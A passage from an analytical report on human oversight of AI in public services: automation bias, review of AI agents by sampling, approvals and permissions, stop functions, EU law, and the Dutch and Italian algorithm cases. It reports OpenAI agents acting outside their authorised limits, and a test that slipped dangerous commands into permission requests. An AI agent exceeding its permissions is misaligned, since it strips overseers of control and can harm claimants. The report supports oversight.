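An office worker may lose skill more gradually. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that automation bias undermines competence by discouraging people from reasoning and checking for themselves. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people who received fluent help from language models felt strongly that they understood the material but learned the least. Such people might not realise that they need more practice. This finding concerns people acquiring knowledge, so it does not show that experts lose skills they already have.

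The problem may therefore be more serious for beginners. In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists corrected 45.5 per cent of the wrong suggestions, and inexperienced ones corrected 19.8 per cent. Many of the experienced radiologists had presumably learned to read images without AI. Trainees who always see a suggestion first might not become as good at spotting wrong ones, even after as many years in the job. If so, a hospital could lose effective oversight as its senior staff retire, even if the software, rules and number of reviewers stay the same.

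As a precaution, caseworkers could assess some files, such as one in 20, before the software shows its score, then compare their assessment with the score before the decision takes effect. The claimant would still benefit from the software, and the caseworker would get regular practice. The office would also learn how accurate its staff are on their own and whether they are getting worse.

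## Control of systems that act faster than people can review

Fraud software gives each claim a single score, which stays on a caseworker's screen until she reads it, so she can assess one file in 20 herself. An AI agent instead uses tools to act, for example by changing records, sending messages or running programs, and it chooses its own steps towards a goal that a person has set. If the welfare office tells an agent to clear its backlog, the agent might read bank statements, request missing payslips, book appointments and write to landlords. Most of these steps are trivial, but together they determine how the office treats thousands of families.

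*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) points out that a user who gives an agent a goal also gives it room to decide how to pursue that goal. A small mistake can then spread quickly because the agent acts across many systems at once. If it confuses two claimants with the same name, it may send three letters and cancel an appointment before anyone checks either file.

### Reviewing every action, or a sample

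If the agent takes 10,000 actions a day and a person needs two minutes to check each one, the checks take 20,000 minutes, or about 333 hours. The office would need 42 full-time reviewers if each checked for eight hours a day without a break, or 56 if each checked for six. An office with a backlog does not have that many staff to spare.

It could instead check 200 random actions, which takes one person six hours and 40 minutes. Let *p* be the share of actions that are wrong. The chance that all 200 are correct is (1 − *p*)^200, so the chance that the sample contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)^200.

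| Share of actions that are wrong | Wrong actions per day | Chance that the sample contains at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 200 | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 87% |
| 1 in 200 | 50 | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2% |

When one action in 200 is wrong, the sample contains on average one of the day's 50 errors, and the other 49 take effect without review. If the reviewer recognises only 40 per cent of the errors she sees, her chance of finding at least one falls from 63 to 33 per cent.

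Sampling works better over time. A reviewer who recognises every error and checks 200 actions a day has a more than 99 per cent chance of finding this fault within five days. She can therefore discover a mistake that the agent keeps making, but will almost certainly miss a single disastrous action.

Some harms become visible only across many actions. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. It declines meetings for good reasons, such as a full diary. Over a week, though, its refusals fall disproportionately on students who want supervision, because their requests tend to arrive at short notice. A reviewer who saw just one of these refusals would approve it. The welfare office's agent could similarly give the earliest appointments to people who answer email within the hour.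 Someone would have to compare waiting times across groups of claimants to notice the pattern.

### How people approve and interrupt agents

Most of the evidence on agents in use comes from programmers, who adopted them first. A coding agent typically asks for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97 per cent of these requests. It also announced that an automated check would replace most requests by default. The company was defending this change, so it had a reason to stress the weaknesses of human approval. A high approval rate also proves little, since most commands are probably harmless.

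In a more informative experiment from the same article, a research vendor gave coding work to 1,053 paid testers and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6 per cent of the time, while the automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

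The published counts also show that the testers would have added little to the automated check, since they refused only six commands that it allowed. If either could have stopped a command, the two together would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6 per cent, compared with 89.0 per cent for the check alone. However, the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so a developer protecting her employer's customer data might review commands more carefully than they did.

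An independent survey suggests that many developers approve some of their coding agents' actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, questioned 203 users of coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who gave their agents more freedom did not make up for it with closer checks or more safeguards. Of those who knew of security or privacy problems with agents, 70 per cent approved actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who did not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents, which matters because heavy users may hear about more problems. The answers are self-reported and the sample is not representative.

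People seem to look more closely when a request gives them something concrete to judge. In the survey, developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code were less likely to approve several risky types of action without close review. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3 per cent of single permission requests.

Experienced users rely less on approval and interrupt more. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40 per cent. Over the same range of experience, the share of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) that users interrupt rises from 5 to about 9 per cent. Anthropic interprets this as a sign of active monitoring.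 The Decoder is more sceptical, remarking in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* that experienced users do not intervene much more often. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, or because the agent was slow or doing too much. The figures therefore do not measure how many harmful actions these users would have caught.

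### Limits on permissions

A welfare office could let its AI agent read the documents for a claim and write drafts, but give it no means of sending a letter or changing a payment. The agent then could not stop anyone's rent money, even if it worked too fast for staff to review or they were too tired to notice a mistake.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a graded approval system for AI agents in scientific computing. Agents can read files freely and edit those in the user's own project, but they need approval to write anywhere else, partly because such an edit could change the agent's own permission settings.

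People also weaken limits themselves. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the software not to ask again about system commands. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They concluded that designers should not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference. They also want permission systems to distinguish between what an agent may do and what the user intended, since an agent with permission to email claimants can email the wrong one.

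The EGE demanded that users be able to intervene in a system or shut it down when they think morality requires it. It also wanted people to decide "whether, when and how to delegate", and permissions let the office do this in advance. But permissions do not help anyone intervene when a permitted action turns out to be wrong.

### Approval for consequential actions

The office could require approval only for actions that are irreversible or have serious consequences. Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built and classed 0.8 per cent as apparently irreversible. At that rate, the welfare office's agent would take 80 such actions a day, and one person could review them all in under seven hours, at five minutes each. The true share at a welfare office is probably higher. Almost half of the actions in the sample concerned software engineering, and Anthropic's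 own model did the classifying. If 5 per cent of the agent's actions needed approval, reviewing them at the same pace would take about 42 hours a day, and the office would need at least six full-time reviewers.

The office also has to decide which actions count as irreversible. A caseworker can restart a stopped payment with one click, but the family may already have lost its flat. The office should therefore judge reversibility by what happens to the claimant, not by whether the software can undo the action.

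The outputs of a fast system do not have to take effect immediately. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* argues that what matters is whether a person can intervene before an output takes effect, however long ago the system produced it. For example, an AI agent can draft 300 letters in a minute, and the office using it can hold them until a caseworker has read them.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes existing products that reduce the number of requests in other ways. Some ask for a single decision on a whole plan. Others let the agent work freely in a sandbox, a closed-off area where its actions cannot affect anything outside, and ask only when an action would cross the boundary.

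For the actions it covers, this arrangement meets the EGE's demand, because none of them happens until a person agrees. It keeps a human in the loop with a manageable workload. Anthropic has made its automated check the default but still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Monitoring and a stop function

For the remaining actions, the office can have someone watch the agent and stop it if necessary. This is part of the real-time layer in Gaube and colleagues' framework. Besides the knowledge and authority that any overseer needs, this person must have a way to intervene that still works by the time they notice the problem.

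Time is the main difficulty. Suppose an agent sends 20 letters a minute with the wrong deadline in them. If the overseer needs three minutes to notice the mistake and press the stop button, it will already have sent the letter to 60 families. An automatic alarm can shorten the delay, for instance by halting the agent when it cancels twice as many appointments in an hour as usual. Similarly, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval if its automated check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session.

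People at the slower layers of oversight can make larger changes. At the systemic layer, an analyst who compares waiting times every month can correct the agent's instructions. At the compliance layer, a data protection officer can insist that the office suspend the agent. But neither can recall a letter that has already gone out. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible where many agents interact, and suggest that such systems may need guardrails that people set before deployment.

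A stop function meets the EGE's demand that people be able to terminate a system, but it meets the demand for intervention only for actions the agent has not yet completed. It also works only if someone is watching or has set an alarm, and according to Wu and colleagues, only 20 per cent of developers log or audit what their agents do.

### Oversight planned before a run

Baum and colleagues argue that reacting to an agent's behaviour is not enough, because checking every action destroys the benefit of using an agent, while reviewing overall patterns comes too late for some harms. They propose adding anticipatory oversight, in which the person responsible writes a "normative agenda" before a run, describing how the agent should act. The table applies the agenda's four kinds of content to the welfare office.

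| Content | Example |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Reduce the backlog, starting with families at risk of eviction |
| Authorisation boundaries | Request documents and book appointments, but never stop or reduce a payment |
| Considerations | People who cannot use email should get the same service as those who can |
| Escalation triggers | Hand the file to a caseworker if records conflict or a claimant mentions losing her home |

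After the run, someone compares the agent's record with the agenda and revises the agenda. For example, a research leader who finds that her agent has been turning away students learns that she cares more about their access to her than she had written down, and adds a line about it. These revisions should improve the agenda over many runs.

Anticipatory oversight requires a system that can take in the reasons behind the rules, including exceptions, instead of a flat list of commands. The system must also produce records that the responsible person can read, and her revisions must reach the agent in time for the next run. Baum and colleagues think that current agents probably do not meet these requirements in any demanding sense. They conclude that, if anticipatory oversight is necessary for effective control, organisations should postpone high-risk agents until they do.

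They also use the agenda to close Matthias's responsibility gap. Whoever sets it must answer for harm within the scope of her role, even if she was careful and could not have foreseen that harm, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. They call this strict moral answerability. She owes an explanation, but she deserves blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened. This gives the family someone to question, which is valuable, but it does not give them compensation, which Baum and colleagues treat as a separate matter. Their account concerns an individual who supervises her own agents, and they say it would need further work to cover an institution. The welfare office can therefore use the method but cannot assume that the theory of responsibility applies to the office.

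An agenda alone fails the EGE's test of intervention. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* argues that, in general, planning beforehand and reviewing afterwards can change how a system decides, but only someone who can act in time can change an individual decision. The escalation triggers are meant to bring such a person in, but they work only if the agenda's author anticipated the right warning signs and the system detects them.

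Some evidence suggests that people write poor rules at first. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Policies the participants wrote themselves blocked fewer cases of overreach than either approval of each action or an automated review. A single simulated day does not test the repeated revision on which anticipatory oversight depends, but an office should not rely on the first draft of its rules. Approval of each action was also flawed, since participants had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

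### Which EU duties reach agents

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. Article 14 applies to an agent only if it is a high-risk AI system, and then only from December 2027. An agent that assesses whether people are eligible for public benefits is on the high-risk list in Annex III. One that only books appointments probably is not, and neither is an ordinary coding agent. Baum and colleagues argue that anticipatory oversight is compatible with Article 14 and may be necessary for effective oversight of high-risk agents. They leave open whether an office that writes its own agenda could change the system so much that the Act would treat the office as the provider.

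The Act also regulates the companies that train general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products. Providers of the most capable models have extra duties because these models may pose systemic risks, meaning risks that could spread widely across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Under Article 55, the provider must test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. These duties have applied since August 2025.

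The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that providers can use to show that they comply. Its chapter on safety and security names four risks that signatories must always assess: harmful manipulation; cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This definition is close to the EGE's concern, but it applies to a model as a whole, so it does not cover a case in which an agent sends the wrong letter to 60 families while the provider can still shut down the model the agent is built on.

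Signatories must set their own criteria for acceptable risk in advance and go ahead with a model only if it meets them. Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict a model's availability on the market, or to withdraw or recall it, but the Act gives the Commission no express power to halt a training run.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in the company's reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for models it was preparing for release. The company announced the pause on 18 August 2026 and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Four weeks later it paused again, saying it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models*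 (2026). It promised to resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The pauses followed incidents in which OpenAI's agents had acted outside their authorised limits. In July the company needed about a week to establish that its own agents were probably responsible for one of these incidents.

OpenAI's managers exercised human-in-command control. Nobody at the company could have read every action its agents took, but the managers could stop the activity, and they did so at considerable commercial cost. The case therefore counts against the idea that people lose the power to stop systems as soon as they become too fast to review.

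It also shows that the power to stop agents depends on noticing a problem, since a company that needs a week to identify its own agents cannot stop them during that week. The second pause suggests that the conditions for restarting matter as much as the ability to stop, because whatever OpenAI changed in August did not prevent another pause in September. OpenAI chose the scope of the pauses and the conditions for ending them, and whether companies should make such decisions is a question for democratic politics.

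### Whether rules and permissions are enough

Anthropic holds that effective oversight requires "being in a position to intervene when it matters", not approving every action. Organisations have long worked this way. The head of a welfare office sets goals and limits, looks at the results and changes the rules, and she is still considered in control even though she does not read every letter her staff send. Requiring people to approve every action may also protect them less than it appears to, if testers let through more than 86 per cent of clearly dangerous commands.

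The comparison with staff has a weakness, which Baum and colleagues acknowledge. A manager can ask a caseworker whether she understands why a rule matters and correct her if she does not, but the same conversation may not change how an agent behaves. The caseworker may also notice that a permitted letter would terrify a recent widow, and telephone her instead. If an agent sends the letter, no person has considered the widow. Someone has only approved a category of letters, much as the user of an autonomous weapon chooses a category of target. On this view, control through rules satisfies the EGE's principle only in name, because people control the system but no person makes the decisions that affect others. Agendas and inspection records can make this worse by becoming what Baum and colleagues call "oversight theatre".

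Rules are enough to control actions that the office can correct before anyone suffers, such as reading files, drafting letters or proposing appointments. But a person should decide whether to stop a family's rent money, because the family is entitled to a hearing first and a permission setting cannot provide one. Such decisions should be a small fraction of the agent's 10,000 daily actions, so a person can consider each one. If there are too many for the staff, the office should slow the agent down.

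## Who answers for an algorithm used by a public authority

A private company answers for its software mainly to its customers and the courts. A welfare office also has to answer to the public, because it spends public money and uses powers parliament gave it. In a representative democracy, voters elect a parliament, parliament passes laws and scrutinises a minister, the minister directs an agency, and the agency's officials decide individual cases. Accountability runs back along the same chain. At each link, someone has to explain her conduct to someone who can question her and impose consequences.

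Courts and ombudsmen can also review decisions from outside the chain. A court can overturn a decision if somebody brings a case. An ombudsman investigates complaints about public bodies and publishes findings, but normally cannot force anyone to act on them.

| Link | What should happen | What an algorithm can break |
|---|---|---|
| Official and claimant | The official explains her decision and can change it | She sees a score without reasons, or has no authority to change the result |
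| Official and agency | Staff tell managers where a rule works badly | Staff do not know the rule, so they cannot report that it is wrong |
| Agency and minister | The agency explains how it applies the law | A supplier wrote the software and keeps it secret. It owes the agency what the contract says, and owes the minister nothing |
| Minister and parliament | The minister defends the rules and their effects | The code contains a rule that no legislature adopted |
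| Parliament and voters | Voters judge the policy | Voters do not know that the software contains a policy |
| Courts and ombudsmen | They examine decisions that people challenge | People do not know that software flagged them, so they do not complain |

Suppose the supplier of the fraud score lowers the default threshold from 80 to 75 in an update, and the welfare office stops 900 more payments that year. If the minister had ordered officials to stop those payments, members of parliament could have asked for the instruction and made her defend it. The update has the same effect on claimants, but the only record of it may be a line in the supplier's release notes.

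Software can also make an authority easier to hold to account. An auditor can run 10,000 old claims through a program and see which claimants it flags as suspects, a test that nobody could run on 500 caseworkers. But the auditor needs access to the program, and in one Dutch case the government refused to disclose its risk model even to a court.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare costs. Between roughly 2005 and 2019 it wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or made them repay far more than they owed. A parent who could not prove that she had paid a few hundred euros of her own contribution often had to repay the whole year's allowance, which could exceed €10,000. Many families fell deep into debt.

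From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk model, trained on past applications, to score each new one. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications by hand, without knowing why the scores were high. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

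So there was a human in the loop, but the official was not told why a file had been marked as high-risk and so had no reasons to assess. An official in that position may well keep looking until she finds a missing receipt. Under the all-or-nothing rule, that could cost the family everything it had received that year.

The European Ombudsman's *Closing Note on the Strategic Initiative on how the European Commission decides* (2024) cites the Dutch childcare allowance affair as an example of algorithmic errors and bias. People also did much of the harm without using a model. In 2014 an anti-fraud team stopped the allowances of parents who used a particular childminding agency, before establishing that they had done anything wrong. The Dutch National Ombudsman criticised this in an August 2017 report on 232 families. Earlier that year one of the tax authority's lawyers had advised compensating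 such parents, but her managers did not follow the advice. The Council of State, the highest Dutch court for these disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, when it decided that the law did allow a proportionate approach.

Members of parliament had demanded a tougher line on benefit fraud. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee blamed the government, parliament and the courts in its report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"). The government resigned in January 2021. Two months later Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party again won the most seats, and he stayed in office. A voter has one vote for everything from taxes to hospitals, so an election is a poor way to judge a single benefit rule. Journalists and a few persistent members of parliament did more for the parents than the election did. The state eventually promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised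 as a victim.

### SyRI and the secret risk model

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, was a Dutch government system for finding possible fraud with benefits, allowances and taxes. It rested on an act of parliament, in force since 2014. The Hague District Court's *ECLI:NL:RBDHA:2020:1878* (2020), the judgment that ended it, describes how it worked:

1. Two or more public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax authority, asked the Minister of Social Affairs to run a project, often in a single neighbourhood.
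2. They supplied files from up to 17 categories of data, including work, housing, debts, education and health insurance. The court found it hard to imagine any personal data that did not qualify.
3. A foundation replaced names with codes and compared the files with a risk model. Each indicator carried points, with more points for rarer circumstances. Anyone at or above a set total became a potential hit, and the foundation restored the names.
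4. Analysts at the labour inspectorate checked the hits for errors and chose whom to report as worth investigating.
5. The minister sent these risk reports to the participating bodies, which had to investigate before taking any decision with legal consequences.

So people examined each case twice before anyone lost a benefit, which is more review than the welfare caseworker with four minutes per file can offer. Several civil-society groups and two individuals sued anyway, and the court ruled for the groups on 5 February 2020. It accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate and pressing aim, but found the legislation "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" and held that it violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

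The government said SyRI was a simple decision tree that compared existing facts. It would not disclose the model or its indicators, because people might then adjust their behaviour. The court therefore could not check the claim or tell whether the model linked fraud to poverty or an immigrant background. There was a real risk that it did, because the government had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts.

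In the court's view, the analysts' review did not remove this danger, because nobody outside could see how they made the final selection. Neither the court nor the people they reported could tell whether the analysts did this well. A risk report could stay in a register for two years, and the person concerned would find out only if she asked or if someone investigated her.

There was also no independent check before each project. Each participating body assessed whether its own data were necessary, but nobody had to assess the combined data. A steering group advised the minister, but its advice was not binding and its members came from bodies with an interest in catching fraudsters. The labour inspectorate sat in that group, could take part in projects and analysed the results.

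SyRI shows that parliament can pass a law authorising an algorithm without seeing the rule the algorithm applies. The act set out the purpose and a government decree listed the types of data, but neither specified which facts would make someone a suspect. Parliament had not approved the indicators, their points or the threshold. In an opinion that the court cited, the Council of State's advisory division had raised a related concern that an authority relying on a self-learning system cannot properly justify its decisions. The court accepted that SyRI did not use such techniques at the time, but noted that the law would have allowed them.

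The government's argument for secrecy deserves some weight. If people know that owning several lock-up garages adds points, a fraudster can register the garages in someone else's name. But the court objected to secrecy without other legal safeguards to compensate, which left room for alternatives such as having an independent body test the model in confidence and publish its findings on errors and bias.

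The court did not decide whether a risk report was an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. It also did not find that SyRI had discriminated, although *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) attributes the system's end to discriminatory practices. According to Privacy First, one of the claimants, the government did not appeal, and Rotterdam and other municipalities had already stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit.

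The court held the two individuals' claims inadmissible, so organisations had to pursue the case. Philip Alston, then the UN special rapporteur on extreme poverty, also submitted a brief that warned of the threat to the poorest, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). Someone who does not know she is in a register is unlikely to sue over it, so the legal challenge depended on groups with lawyers and money.

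### How Italian judges dealt with an algorithm that assigned teachers

After a 2015 school reform, Italy's education ministry had an algorithm assign teachers to posts across the country. Some teachers were assigned to provinces far from home. They could not find out why their ranking and preferences had produced that result, and the officials who issued the assignments could not tell them.

A regional court in Rome held that software could not replace an official's judgement in such a procedure. Italy's Council of State, the highest administrative court, took a different view in two rulings of 2019. In the April ruling, it welcomed software for large numbers of standard decisions, which software can make more quickly and consistently than people. But it held that the rule inside the algorithm is still an administrative rule made by people, and that those affected must be able to understand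 it and a judge must be able to review it fully. The assignments were impossible to understand, and the Council considered this defect serious enough to invalidate the procedure.

In December it set out three principles, which AteneoWeb's *Algoritmi in ambito amministrativo il Consiglio di Stato delinea i limiti* summarises:

- **Knowability:** everyone has a right to know that an automated process is making a decision about them, and to receive meaningful information about its logic.
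- **Non-exclusivity:** a decision with legal or similarly significant effects must not rest on the automated process alone. Someone must be able to check the result and confirm or refute it.
- **Non-discrimination:** the authority should use suitable mathematical or statistical methods, so that errors and biased data do not lead to discrimination.

The Council also rejected commercial secrecy as an excuse. A company that supplies software used to exercise public power accepts the transparency that this requires. This brings the supplier partly into the chain of responsibility, because the authority can no longer tell a teacher that only the supplier knows how the software works.

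Carloni's *I principi della legalità algoritmica* divides the Italian case law into two phases. Judges first argued over whether an algorithm was strictly a tool and whether an official's discretion limited its use, and then turned to the three principles. The later approach is better, since even a simple tool can apply a bad rule to thousands of people.

The second principle is also harder to apply to teaching posts than to benefits. A caseworker can restore a family's wrongly stopped rent money without taking money from another family, but an official who gives one teacher the post in Naples has to take it from another, who may then have a claim to a third post. A reviewer can correct an isolated data error before the school year starts, but if the matching rule is faulty, the ministry has to fix it and run the procedure again.

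Benelli (2025), in *I sistemi di IA nella giurisprudenza*, quotes another Council of State ruling that distinguishes algorithmic decisions from software that only supports decisions "rigorously" left to people. The distinction is reasonable, but an authority can exploit it. The Dutch childcare model would have counted as support because officials took the decisions, yet the parents needed to know its logic at least as much as the teachers did.

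### Which failures an overseer could have prevented

The following table assumes a conscientious official with enough time, training and authority to change an individual result.

| Failure | Could she have prevented it? | Where the remedy lay |
|---|---|---|
| The childcare model used nationality | Only if she could see the factors behind a score | Legal and statistical checks before use |
| Parents had to repay a whole year's allowance over a small gap | No, as long as the courts upheld the rule | Legislation and case law |
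| Managers ignored warnings in the childcare affair | No, their own lawyer had already warned them | Management and the minister |
| SyRI produced false hits | Often, and the analysts had that task | Better review, with a record that others can check |
| SyRI's indicators stayed secret | No | Legislation and independent testing |
| The Italian algorithm sent a teacher to an unexplained post | Yes for an isolated error, no for a faulty matching rule | A published and tested rule |

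The failure in the second row was probably the most harmful, and even the best human oversight would not have cured it. An official who reclaimed a full year's allowance was applying the rule correctly as the courts then understood it, so she had no machine error to override. She could have protested, and perhaps should have, but the power to change the rule lay with the ministry, parliament and the Council of State.

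### Impact assessments and the EU database

The AI Act gives public deployers two duties that start before anyone decides an individual case. Under Article 27, a public authority must assess the effect of most high-risk AI systems on fundamental rights before it first uses them. For the fraud score, the welfare office would have to describe:

- how it will use the score, and for how long and how often
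- which groups the score is likely to affect
- what specific harm those groups might suffer
- how people will oversee the system
- what the office will do if the harm occurs, including how claimants can complain

The assessment could have helped the childcare parents. An official who had to write down which groups the model might harm, and how, would have struggled to leave out people without Dutch nationality. The office must send its results to a market surveillance authority, but it does not need that authority's approval before it starts using the system, and Article 27 does not oblige it to consult claimants. An office can therefore identify a serious risk, describe a weak remedy and go ahead.

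The second duty is registration. Public authorities must enter their use of most high-risk systems in an EU database, with a summary of the impact assessment, and they may not use a system that its provider has not registered. A journalist or a member of parliament could search the database, find the fraud score and ask the minister about it, which would repair the fifth link in the chain with little effort.

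Police and migration authorities are exempt from much of this openness. They too must assess the impact on fundamental rights. But their high-risk systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, including biometric systems, are registered in a secure section of the database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Even there, the police do not have to include the summary of their assessment.

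Secrecy can protect an investigation, but the exception covers whole fields of public power. Withholding only the details that help suspects escape would be enough, and authorities could still publish the system's purpose, its supplier and an outline of the risks. The lack of public information is especially serious for asylum seekers, who cannot vote in the country that decides their claim and so cannot hold its government to account through elections. They depend more than citizens do on courts, journalists and organisations that know which systems exist.

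The Act's definition of AI creates another gap because, as the European Ombudsman notes, it leaves out systems that only execute rules written entirely by people. If SyRI really was a simple decision tree with predetermined indicators, it might have fallen outside the Act, and so might the Italian matching algorithm. The childcare model learned from data, so it would probably have counted as AI. A person harmed by simpler software has to rely on older law, such as the right to good administration. According to Leiden University's *Melanie Fink Presents on 'Good Administration in the Age of AI'*, Fink similarly argued to the Ombudsman's office in June 2025 that Article 41 of the Charter can fill gaps in the scope of the digital laws.

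Article 27 is also among the high-risk rules that the EU has postponed, so authorities do not have to carry out these assessments yet.

### The Commission's own use of AI

The Commission wrote the first draft of the AI Act and uses AI itself. In March 2024 Emily O'Reilly, then European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry into three tools that the Commission was developing or buying. The first would summarise public comments on the Commission's proposals and detect whether people agreed with them. The second would help officials in competition cases search company documents, which can number in the millions in a single case. The third, called CHAI, would research and draft replies to complaints that member states had broken EU law.

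The Commission insisted that its staff would stay in control, but O'Reilly was not fully satisfied. For example, if the search tool ranks a million documents and officials have time for only the top 5,000, they can assess those freely but will never see the rest. She concluded that such tools may "semi-automate" decisions. She also doubted that human oversight could ever be comprehensive, because an official who repeated all of the software's work would lose the time it was supposed to save.

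In her closing note of December 2024, she also asked whether using powerful AI amounts to delegating power. Under CJEU case law, EU institutions may delegate clearly defined executive powers that they can strictly review, but not a wide discretion to make policy choices. The comparison is imperfect because those cases concern bodies that can hold legal powers, which software cannot, but it still gives officials a practical test. Sorting complaints by country is a defined task that someone can check against objective criteria, while choosing which complaints deserve the Commission's attention involves a policy choice.

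According to the European Ombudsman's (2024) report of a meeting with Commission staff, the Commission may drop some of a tool's functions to keep it out of the high-risk class. This can be sensible if it removes the riskiest function, but it can also leave a tool that still influences decisions exempt from the duties that apply to high-risk systems. The Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, therefore wanted the Commission to apply the principles of good administration to every tool that supports its decisions. In her view, officials should verify a tool's proposals instead of rubber-stamping them, and managers should encourage officials to depart from those proposals where necessary. She also suggested a public register and some form of consultation, although the Commission maintained that it had no duty to consult outsiders.

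None of this binds the Commission, which O'Reilly invited to take her observations into account when she closed the inquiry. Her successor, Teresa Anjinho, has continued the work. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* reported three open inquiries about AI in the EU administration in 2026.

One European Ombudsman inquiry began when a Polish company that had lost a bid for an EU grant complained that the outside experts who assessed its proposal had left the work to AI. Some experts admitted using AI, but only for ancillary tasks. According to the summary in the Ombudsman's *Search inquiries*, Ombudsman Anjinho found insufficient grounds to pursue the company's own case in her decision of 3 November 2026, but she criticised the system of records. The Commission now limits experts to ancillary uses of AI and requires them to document their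 use, but they hand over these records only after somebody complains. She suggested that experts provide them from the start. An unsuccessful applicant can hardly complain about a tool she does not know an expert used. The expert and the company behind the AI are also both outside the Commission's normal chain of command.

### Three proposals for repairing the chain

Researchers disagree about where authorities should put their effort, and Levitina wants better individual oversight. She points out that the GDPR requires human involvement but sets no quality requirements for the people involved, and that those affected have no influence over who reviews their case. In her view, authorities should define the skills, performance and even moral character they expect of reviewers, and include the reviewers in the same impact assessment as the software. They should also tell people how the software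 and the official divide the work.

Most of this is sound, although a test of moral character would be easy to abuse. But even good reviewers work in ordinary offices, where oversight can be difficult. Constantino (2022), in *Exploring article 14 of the EU AI proposal*, argues that the duty of oversight may fail in street-level bureaucracies, organisations such as police departments whose front-line staff deal directly with the public. The proposed Article 14 contained little about the responsibilities of overseers in these organisations.

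In *Beyond Human Oversight*, Hirvonen and Westerling argue that legislators should rely less on individuals and require quality management systems in public administration, instead of making "false promises" about human oversight. Their model is Article 17 of the AI Act, which obliges providers to document how they design, test and monitor a high-risk system. An authority using this approach could examine 500 decisions a month, compare error rates between groups and treat a rise in errors as a fault in the process. These checks might have revealed that the childcare model selected too many parents without Dutch nationality, which no official could see from one file.

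But someone has to decide what counts as quality. An agency that measures success by the money it recovers would have rated the all-or-nothing rule as excellent. Article 17 also applies only to providers, so a welfare office that buys its software would need a similar duty of its own.

Drawing on research into professional expertise, Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that people learn to oversee AI by working with others, and that AI can weaken those contacts. A caseworker who sees a score of 87 that looks certain may no longer ask the colleague at the next desk, who remembers a similar father with two accounts. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49 per cent more often than humans did, and users preferred the models that did so. She wants professionals to keep talking to each other, even when they disagree, and to work with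 developers on data and monitoring. Her account of oversight also covers professionals' relationships with the people affected by their decisions.

Her account fits the childcare affair well, because the tax authority had a lawyer who saw the problem and managers who did not listen. It is harder to turn into a legal duty, because a law can require caseworkers and developers to meet every month but cannot make them speak frankly. Close relationships can also help a team defend a bad practice.

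For an authority that makes thousands of similar decisions, quality management should come first, because it can reveal patterns that individual reviewers miss. To work well, it needs to be combined with the other two proposals. Competent caseworkers have to judge the sampled files, and the people who run the checks have to hear from claimants, since parents knew what was wrong with the childcare allowance years before the government admitted it. A welfare office could ask a claimants' organisation to help choose what the monthly checks measure, and send the results to parliament as well as to the minister.

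## Democratic control over what may be delegated to machines

Somebody has to decide to use a fraud score before monthly checks on it can begin. The EGE's undefined term "democratic prerequisites" is relevant to that decision. It could mean that AI must not damage democracy, that rules on AI are legitimate only if people make them democratically, or that democracy itself requires humans to stay in control.

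### What "democratic prerequisites" can mean

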